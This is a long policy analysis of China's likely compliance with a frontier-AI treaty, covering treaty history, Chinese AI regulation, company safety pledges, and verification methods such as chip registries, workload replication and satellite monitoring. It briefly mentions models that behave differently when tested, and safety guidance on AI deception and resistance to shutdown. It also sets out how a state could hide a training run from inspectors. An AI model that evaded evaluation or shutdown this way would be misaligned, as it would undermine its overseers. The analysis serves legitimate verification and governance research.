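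China had reason to expect that being open about COVID-19 would hurt it. Within weeks of its public warning, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from China, against WHO advice. A government that reported a runaway AI system could likewise face export bans or demands to shut down its laboratories.

The American record on the regulations is not reassuring either. The United States rejected amendments to them that other governments adopted after the pandemic, and then left the WHO in January 2026.

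### What happened after outsiders found out

In most of these cases, China changed its conduct only after outsiders found a problem or an insider revealed it. It cracked down on CFC-11 after foreign scientists detected the emissions, and it released the virus's genome after Zhang had. It cancelled the chemical sale to Iran after American officials complained.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases aren't a random sample. Foreigners wouldn't hear about violations that stayed secret, and they probably wouldn't hear about ones that Chinese officials found and stopped themselves. Promises that China keeps also attract few investigations. The cases therefore can't show how often China complies, or how often it corrects itself without pressure.

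Two cases show that detection is not always enough to secure compliance. In the White House Rose Garden in 2015, Xi Jinping said that China did not intend to militarise its artificial islands in the South China Sea. China later put missiles there, which it describes as defensive equipment on its own territory. Britain says that China's 2020 security law for Hong Kong broke the 1984 treaty that promised the city a high degree of autonomy for 50 years, while China says that Hong Kong is its internal affair.

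China has also refused to accept a binding ruling. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled for the Philippines on almost every claim in a case about the South China Sea. China had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which made the ruling binding even though China took no part in the case. Williams (2020), in *International Law with Chinese Characteristics*, notes that Beijing still published long legal arguments that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. It evidently wanted to look law-abiding, but not enough to give up its claims. The United States did much the same in 1986, when it rejected an International Court of Justice ruling over its support for rebels in Nicaragua.

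China has corrected violations most readily when they earned money for companies and did little for the state. It has resisted when territory, political control or an important military partner was at stake. Frontier AI models matter to both China's economy and its armed forces, so they are more like the missiles it supplied to Pakistan than the banned chemicals its companies used in insulating foam. If a foreign government detected a forbidden Chinese model, China would probably deny it at first, and the foreign government would probably need to offer or threaten something before China gave the model up.

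### Suspended talks and Taiwan

China has often publicly broken off contact with other governments to protest over a separate issue. It cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. One was the regular consultation between the two countries' navies and air forces, which the governments had agreed to in 1998 to prevent accidents. China also suspended talks with the United States on climate change and drugs.

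The next crisis came while most of these contacts were still suspended. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to call his Chinese counterpart that day. The telephone link worked, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Senior military talks resumed only at the end of 2023, after the two presidents met at Woodside.

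American and Chinese officials met once to discuss nuclear arms control, in Washington in November 2023, before China suspended the talks on 17 July 2024 because the United States had sold more weapons to Taiwan. China still accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and AI four months later. By 2026 officials were discussing nuclear weapons again, mostly alongside meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

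The practice is much older than Xi's government, and both countries have used it. Gallagher lists suspensions of military contacts after the 1989 Tiananmen killings, the 1995 visit to the United States by Taiwan's president, and the 1999 American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. After the bombing, China also stopped almost all talks on weapons proliferation until July 2000. The United States ended exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories in 1999 over allegations of Chinese spying. In 2023 it postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing because of the balloon.

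China seems to regard talks as part of its wider relationship with the United States, while American officials more often hope to protect them from political disputes. Both views are defensible, but a channel for AI incidents would work only if both governments protected it from those disputes.

Disputes over Taiwan are therefore a bigger threat to such a channel than secret cheating. The United States has sold weapons to Taiwan under every president since 1979, and US law commits it to providing them, so China will keep having a reason to suspend contact. China could suspend an agreement to exchange information about testing methods for the same reason.

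Secret cheating would be a greater danger to a cap on training compute than open withdrawal. China has suspended talks over Taiwan much more readily than it has abandoned treaties. It stayed in the Paris Agreement when it stopped climate talks in 2022, and it did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention during any of its disputes over Taiwan. The main evidence against this distinction between talks and treaties is China's record on its missile export promises. Medeiros thought that China had increased its missile technology exports around 2000 partly because it objected to American plans for missile defence, including possible sales to Taiwan.

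A dispute over Taiwan could also make cheating easier. After an arms sale to Taiwan, for example, China could keep out AI inspectors, as Russia did with American nuclear inspectors during its war in Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation altogether. It said it would still respect the limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. The stations on Jeju and Hateruma, by contrast, kept measuring Chinese air throughout the suspensions of 2022 and 2024, because they did not need China's cooperation.

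## Whether Beijing could bind its own AI developers and its next leaders

A Chinese government that meant to keep an AI treaty would still have to make its developers comply. For example, factories in eastern China kept making CFC-11, a chemical used to produce foam, after Beijing had reported that production had ended. AI laboratories are fewer and easier to find than foam factories, but they are also worth far more to the officials who would have to restrain them.

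### From a treaty to a laboratory

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratifies important treaties. Chinese law requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it, so a Chinese leader can't legally withdraw alone, though American presidents have done so. In practice, the committee approves what the party leadership has already decided.

China would need domestic rules to apply an AI treaty to companies such as DeepSeek, because ratification alone would not specify what they must do. Beijing usually writes such rules for technical treaties, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention with its 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals. For AI, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, could change the conditions for releasing a model. The industry ministry could set standards for data centres, and the commerce ministry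 could stop companies from exporting models. The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, which gives its orders more weight than an ordinary ministry's.

The party can also influence companies directly. Most large technology firms have a party committee, and a state-backed fund holds a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese unit and a seat on its board. A party secretary could pass on an order to stop a training run before any ministry had drafted a rule. This would be less useful to Beijing if the company and the city government both wanted the run to continue and Beijing had not heard about it.

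Chinese courts can punish a company, but they do not constrain the Communist Party. Citizens cannot sue over acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. The 2023 Foreign Relations Law also requires that carrying out a treaty not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. American law on chemical weapons inspections has a similar exception, but an American president who used it would face more public questioning than a Chinese leader would.

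### What Chinese regulators already control

China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022, on synthetic voices and faces since early 2023, and on generative AI since August 2023. Article 17 of the generative AI rules requires a company whose service could influence public opinion to pass a government security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Companies had registered 346 services by April 2025, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

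Companies take these rules seriously. Matt Sheehan notes in Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* that testing requirements delayed some early launches and drove some firms out of generative AI. But the rules exempt research and internal tools, so a lab could use a very dangerous model in its own work without registering it. Lawfare notes that the rules mainly protect the party's control of information.

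The documents that deal most directly with catastrophe are not binding. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, named loss of control as a risk and recommended circuit breakers under human authority. It also acknowledged that criminals could misuse open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its response to that risk unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of how security flaws spread from such models. The Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to write new binding law, relying instead on guidance from TC260, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

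| Control | Legal force | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Binding | Slight: public services only, mostly content |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Binding | General duties on AI risk monitoring and oversight |
| Safety framework, versions 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Direct: loss of control, and in 3.0 deception and resistance to shutdown |
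| Export controls on AI, October 2026 | Draft | Partial: hacking tools and powerful models sent abroad |
| Rules for the whole life of a model, announced November 2026 | Not yet published | Potentially the most direct |

The planned AI legislation could matter most. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the commission was speeding up legislation to cover AI from development to operation. According to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws, and the rules would extend to computing power. A compute cap or a duty to report incidents would need that kind of law.

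But Wang also promised companies transition periods and room for trial and error. The government had listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not produce one, and a justice official again called comprehensive AI legislation a priority in May 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. Draft data rules published in late November returned to familiar concerns. They would forbid AI output that endangers national security or departs from mainstream values, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

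Washington has fewer written rules but showed in June 2026 that it can also act fast. Three days after Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export law to bar all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Hogue-Spears argues that China could add tests for hacking and autonomy to its registration system without a new legal theory. That is probably right for models about to go on sale, but neither government has shown that it can stop a training run.

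### What the companies promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American AI evaluator METR, included all three among the signatories that had not published a framework.

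In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments organised by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, to be open about the models' abilities and limits, and to take precautions with open-source releases. Singer notes that these commitments resemble the Seoul ones, sometimes word for word, but put much less weight on red lines. A company could therefore keep the Chinese pledge without saying what risks would make it stop developing or deploying a model.

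AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by late 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. It also noted that DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the domestic pledge in July 2025. The best Chinese framework that year came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI.

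The finding still held for Z.ai in mid-2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The index did not grade MiniMax or 01.AI, and neither is known to have published one since.

Western signatories have a better record of publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all done so, though the French company Mistral has not. But the institute's reviewers found that the first four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. xAI's case shows the risk of relying on self-reporting. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own account.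 By the following summer, the reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and gave it a failing grade.

Two Chinese companies have since made a bigger sacrifice than publishing a document requires. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In October Moonshot, which is not known to have signed the Seoul commitments, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

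The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the new model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the curbs. Moonshot gave up some performance in a competitive market without a treaty requiring it to. But the new model still beat its predecessor, which The Next Web says scored 33%. Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid open releases that push the absolute frontier of hacking ability. Under that standard, each stronger American model would let Moonshot release a stronger one too.

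The Chinese AI industry's failure to publish the frameworks it promised in Seoul is weak evidence about how it would treat a treaty, because the promise was voluntary and Beijing never ordered companies to keep it. The same industry has registered hundreds of services under Article 17. Chinese developers seem to comply when regulators can withhold approval, so their compliance with a treaty would depend on whether Beijing turned it into rules enforced that way.

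### Two dozen laboratories against 50,000 exporters

Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, makes the optimistic case in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay published by China Focus. He argues that American tariffs and export controls failed because they had to work on some 50,000 exporters who could reroute goods through Vietnam or Mexico. By contrast, perhaps two dozen organisations across the United States and China train frontier models. Most of them are close to the state, and officials could summon their chief executives by name.

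Beijing has repeatedly intervened in the business of technology companies. In July 2026 the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start.

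These cases show that Beijing can stop a company when China's leaders want to. In each case, though, the state was protecting something it valued, such as its technology or its authority over finance. An AI treaty would require it to hold back companies it was counting on to catch up with the United States. Those companies' close ties to the state would then help enforce the treaty only if the state wanted to comply.

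Andrade also warns that the number of laboratories won't stay small, so a rule written for twenty could soon have to cover many more. Chinese laboratories are selling access to their models across South-East Asia and the Middle East, and developers keep learning to train strong models with less computing power.

### Growth targets, provinces and the army

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, shows how much a domestic regulator would have to do under an ambitious agreement. The proposal would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years and require each country to license models above a certain size. National regulators, independent of politicians, could shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

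China has no AI regulator independent of the Communist Party. Its agencies tend to enforce rules in campaigns, strictly while a subject is a priority and loosely afterwards. If the leadership decided that a particular model mattered for national strength, a regulator could hardly overrule that decision. It would more likely make small concessions, such as accepting a late report or a weak test, until a laboratory was well past the agreement's limit.

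The leadership has also told the whole country to use AI. Its "AI Plus" plan sets a target of more than 70% penetration for new AI devices and agents by 2027, and 90% by 2030. Provincial officials advance their careers by delivering growth and investment, and a successful laboratory brings both. China Media Project thinks such goals often override safety rules in practice. Its example is Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 by 2027. Within months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had safety standards for such vehicles.

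Air pollution is a closer parallel, because Beijing did want its rules obeyed. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed once the central government bypassed local officials and sent its own inspectors. Beijing could do the same with data centres, but it would need inspectors who could tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. For example, a company might train several models below the limit and then merge them, while its paperwork still looked correct.

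The armed forces would be even harder to supervise than companies. They answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the ministries that regulate companies. Even Xi may not know everything they do. In 2023 he replaced the commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, amid a scandal over corruption that had apparently gone on for years. American civilian regulators also have little access to classified military work.

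Civil nuclear power is the best counterexample to the pessimistic view. China's nuclear regulators are competent even though they aren't independent of the party, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese plants alongside them. Most accounts describe the system as a success. A few large state companies run the reactors, which also supports Andrade's point about small numbers. A treaty could therefore require technical skill and outside checks from China without requiring independent regulators, which its political system won't allow.

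The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. Because China already has nuclear weapons, it chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and its military sites are exempt. It also gains nothing by running an unsafe reactor. Nuclear inspection shows that Chinese agencies can work with foreign inspectors on a sensitive technology, but not that they would do so at a laboratory whose work Beijing wanted to keep secret.

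### Models that nobody can recall

A government can't recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone may have a copy. Z.ai has conceded that once it releases GLM-5.3's weights it won't be able to control how people modify the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So if a treaty banned the release of models above some level of danger, Beijing could punish a company that broke the ban but couldn't undo the release. American companies publish some of their models too, but open release is central to how Chinese companies compete.

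Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that put Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, about six months behind the leading American models. Beijing has so far accepted the risk of releasing such models openly. In July Xi called for countries to encourage open source, and releases have continued (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that officials may treat the most sensitive models more strictly.

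The export controls drafted in October come closest to such a system. They would restrict exports of a model's weights if it was trained on "important data" and either has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that open-source exports could get automatic licences. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

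Even if licenses were granted automatically, officials would get a list of what companies were about to publish, and they could later turn the licensing process into a real review. A Lawfare article predicts that Beijing will tighten the rules once hackers use an open Chinese model in a way that embarrasses the party. That is plausible, but Beijing could not recall the model the hackers had used.

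### Commitments after Xi

Xi could commit China quickly because he doesn't have to win over an opposition party or an independent legislature. China ratified the WAICO agreement less than four months after signing it. But Beijing can also delay indefinitely when it prefers to, and it still hasn't ratified the test ban treaty after 30 years.

Xi's power also makes a commitment easier to abandon. He defended the zero-Covid policy for almost three years, then dropped most of it within weeks in December 2022. He could leave an AI treaty as abruptly, and few people in China could publicly object.

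Xi's successors would inherit the legal obligation, and China has a fairly good record of staying in formal treaties when its leaders change. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention under Jiang Zemin, and both Hu Jintao and Xi stayed in them. The main reason for doubt is the 1984 declaration on Hong Kong. China never formally withdrew from it, but in 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called it a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. A later leader might likewise keep an AI treaty in name but treat its limits as outdated.

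Whether the next leader kept the agreement would depend heavily on how the succession happened. Xi is 73, the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and he has no publicly designated heir. A successor who took over in an orderly way, with party and ministry officials already used to enforcing the treaty, would have little reason to reopen it. One who came to power after Xi's sudden death or illness might need the army's support, and would find it harder to deny the generals an AI system they wanted.

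The party holds its next congress in 2027. If Xi takes another five-year term there, he could still be in charge when Trump leaves office, and the first change of leader under an AI treaty signed soon would probably be in Washington.

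## Whether violations could be detected

By early 2022, American officials knew from their own export data that China had missed its purchase targets under the Phase One trade deal. They didn't need inspectors in China. An AI agreement would be much harder to monitor, because an inspector would have to find out what thousands of identical chips had been used for. Chips training a forbidden model look just like chips running an email assistant.

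David Sacks and the R Street Institute conclude that nobody could verify an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, think governments eventually could. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI think it is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments want it badly enough. MIRI wants such an agreement, so it has a reason to be hopeful, but the two researchers are frank about the weaknesses of most of the methods they describe.

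### What inspectors count

Trade monitors track prices and cargoes. Governments publish their tariffs, and customs officers at both ends record each shipment. These records are much less useful for detecting hidden subsidies or forced technology transfers.

Arms inspectors count large or rare objects. Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many missiles and bombers they had and where they kept them, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weighs and samples nuclear material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and tries to detect within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

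An AI inspector could count chips, measure electricity, examine records of training runs, or test how finished models behave. Counting chips is the easiest of these, but an inspector would learn little from it about how dangerous a model is. Behavioural tests measure the danger most directly, though a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Baker and colleagues would build a verification system around chips, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space.

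The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has barely changed, so the IAEA can keep the same threshold for decades. But developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. They can also copy a finished model in minutes, which a country cannot do with a hidden missile.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four questions: whether the declared chips did the work their owner reported, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the known data centres also did work their owners left out, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so answering three of the questions very well achieves little if the fourth goes unanswered.

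### Registries and inspections

The simplest proposal is a registry in which every owner of AI chips reports how many it has and where they are, and updates the entry after each sale. Inspectors then visit, count a random sample and check each chip's identity. Cameras and jointly guarded entrances stop the owner from moving chips out between visits. The INF Treaty is a precedent, since American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile plant and Soviet inspectors lived near an American one in Utah.

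A registry and inspections can detect chips missing from declared sites. No international registry exists, but one would require no new technology and would put only modest secrets at risk. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but Washington and Moscow gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same danger.

The main weakness is chips that never entered the registry. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track new chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips and a warehouse of AI chips is hard to tell from other buildings. But millions of older chips are already in use, and governments would have to find those through sales records, intelligence and voluntary declarations.

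Several servers in known places could also locate a chip by sending it messages and timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The method gives only a rough location, and it depends on a secret key inside the chip. Nobody is sure that today's chips protect such keys well enough against a determined government.

### Checking what the chips did

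Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal whether it has been training a forbidden model. One way to find out is to make the developer keep a detailed record of each training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. An inspector picks segments of the run at random, repeats them on other chips, and checks whether the results roughly match the record. If the developer had invented 5% of the segments, and repeating an invented segment always exposed it, an inspector who repeated 60 segments would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented segment.

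This method confirms what the developer declared. To find work the developer left out, inspectors would compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done in that time, using power meters or devices that sample the data passing between chips. These measurements are imprecise, so they suit an agreement that can tolerate a few per cent of unexplained use. An agreement may not be able to tolerate that much if a small share of the chips is enough for a dangerous model.

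Checks on workloads also put the most valuable secrets at risk, because the records contain the model itself. The inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted, which could take in a great deal of information but release only a short answer, such as "compliant". Nobody has built one for this purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a small pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which security features in the chips let testers evaluate a model confidentially.

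Baker and colleagues doubt that such features would stop a government. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections in leading companies' chips, and a flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. The RAND team therefore also looks at separate devices that both sides could take apart and examine before inspectors add them to existing chips.

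Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips in a group could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. A group could still answer users' questions in text but could not easily combine with other groups to train a large model. The restriction would also hinder legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods might weaken it.

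### Satellites, informants and staff

National technical means are the only layer of verification that doesn't need the other side's permission. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat from cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies can track purchases, intercept messages and recruit informants. These methods could reveal an undeclared site. But satellites can't show what a chip is computing, and they often can't distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. A government also may not want to reveal how it knows about a violation, which makes it harder to convince others that the violation happened.

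Employees are another source of evidence. Inspectors could interview engineers about their work, or meet them regularly in private so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see part of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot a lie. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But a government planning to cheat would use a small, carefully vetted group, and the number of witnesses will fall as AI takes over more of the work. Interviews could also expose trade secrets unless both sides agreed on the questions.

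The estimates below are Scher and Thiergart's, from November 2024. They cover the time needed to design a method and put it into use.

| Method | Estimated time | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Under 1 year | Location and size of data centres |
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | Layout and security of the site |
| Jointly guarded entrances | Under 2 years | Movement of equipment |
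| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Rough location |
| Sensors on chips | 1 to 3 years | How busy the chips are |
| Repeating declared training work | 1 to 5 years | Models, data and code, if security fails |
| A data centre both sides trust | 1 to 6 years | The same |
| Tamper-proof monitoring device beside each chip | 2 to 5 years | Little, if it works as designed |
| Satellites | Under 1 year | Buildings, cooling and power equipment |
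| Informants, interviews and whistleblowers | Under 1 year | Whatever the staff know |

These figures assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Baker and colleagues give no dates. They expect that methods relying on people could be used with little preparation, but they are unsure how well these would work. They think a cheater could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

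Two years have passed since the earlier report, but the development timeline starts only when someone funds the work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading family of monitoring devices in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. By comparison, a single large Chinese data centre costs several billion dollars.

Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods, each with a 25% chance of catching a violation, would catch about 58% of violations, just enough to deter cheating in the earlier invented example with a decisive lead. But a security service good enough to silence whistleblowers would probably also be good at stopping spies, so the true figure would be lower.

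### How small a forbidden training run could be

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a government wanted to complete one secretly in 100 days. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages at 40% of its peak speed, and that it needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The number of chips required is

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000,

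where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. They would draw about 40 megawatts.

Better algorithms may keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year.

| | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
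| Now | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1 MW |

The result depends heavily on that rate. At the threefold annual gain that Scher and Thiergart used, the run would still need about 3,200 chips after two years. At a sixfold gain, it would need only about 130 after three years, so one of their isolated groups of 128 chips could nearly complete the run alone. A government willing to wait could also use fewer chips, since about 8,000 could finish the original run in a year.

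A site that draws 40 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites. Scher and Thiergart think one that draws 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, is too small to find by its power use. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over several sites. If so, power use would stop being a reliable warning sign within about a year.

The smaller runs in the table would stay under a cap of 10^26 operations but produce models just as capable as the run the cap banned. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A cap at that level would have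 allowed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders who infer compute from a model's ability could wrongly accuse a developer of breaking the cap.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. That leaves a good margin for error, but inspectors would have to monitor universities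 and small companies as well as the leading developers.

### Counting China's chips

American officials have no reliable count of China's chips. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up imports, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity and got the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. A colleague worked backwards from how much AI the Chinese use and got 2.8 million. The match is limited evidence that the estimates are right, because the second assumes that 20% of the chips are running at any moment. If the true share were 10% or 30%, both of which the colleague considers possible, the total would be about 5.6 million or 1.9 million. The 29,000 chips in the worked example are about 1% of either analyst's main estimate.

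Some of the uncertainty comes from chips made in China. Nvidia's sales records can show where its chips first went, but the US government has no such records for Huawei's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, mainly because China is short of advanced memory. But the share that the US government can't trace will grow as Chinese production grows, and a registry would then depend on inspectors getting into Chinese chip plants. Export controls keep China's stock of chips smaller, but they also encourage Chinese companies to make their own or buy smuggled ones.

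Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total at the time. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, a gap large enough for about 45 runs like the one in the example. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason to hide them even if they don't want to break an AI agreement, because declaring them would expose the smugglers and might cut off future supplies. Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty to get an accurate registry.

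Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates this capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Inspections within China, however thorough, would miss all of it. These chips may be easier to monitor than the ones in China, since the companies that rent them out could identify their customers and report large training runs. But the host countries' governments would have to take part, and a customer could use a front company. The institute's total for China, including rented chips, is 4.6 million, well above ChinaTalk's, though some of the difference may be recent growth.

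China's secrecy laws would also make violations harder to detect. In 2023 Beijing widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. The data security law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official permission. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about an undeclared training run could go to prison. China could pass an exemption, but engineers would have to trust it before they would talk to inspectors.

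The Chinese government has allowed foreign inspections under pressure before. For more than a decade, it cited state secrets to keep American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies could be removed from American exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American regulator said it had obtained complete access for the first time, after its inspectors had spent several weeks working in Hong Kong. But audit files are much less sensitive than frontier models, and American companies and the Pentagon would also resist letting Chinese inspectors examine their models.

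### What outsiders can see at Horinger

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity without access to it, as they have for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On the assumptions above, the site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

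Epoch AI tracked the site building by building. In March 2026 its analysts judged that one building was not yet fully in use, because they saw no water vapour above its new cooling towers and a crane was still overhead. By 12 May they could see signs of moving fans and cars parked outside, so they counted it as operational. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they estimated the power supply from the size of the cooling equipment and the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Their power estimate for four buildings, one of them not yet running, was 286 megawatts. This is plausible, because the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230.

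This is impressive work with commercial photographs, and intelligence agencies have better ones. The first building, at 42 megawatts, was about the size of the secret site in the worked example. But Huawei had announced the project, and officials had held a groundbreaking ceremony. Epoch AI's timeline also has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026, a gap long enough for two 100-day runs. The analysts can't tell what the chips are doing, either. If their chip estimate were 10% too low, the uncounted chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a year.

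Many sites have had no such scrutiny. Epoch AI's public tracker, *AI data centers*, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Satellite images are still a useful check on what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with photographs of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

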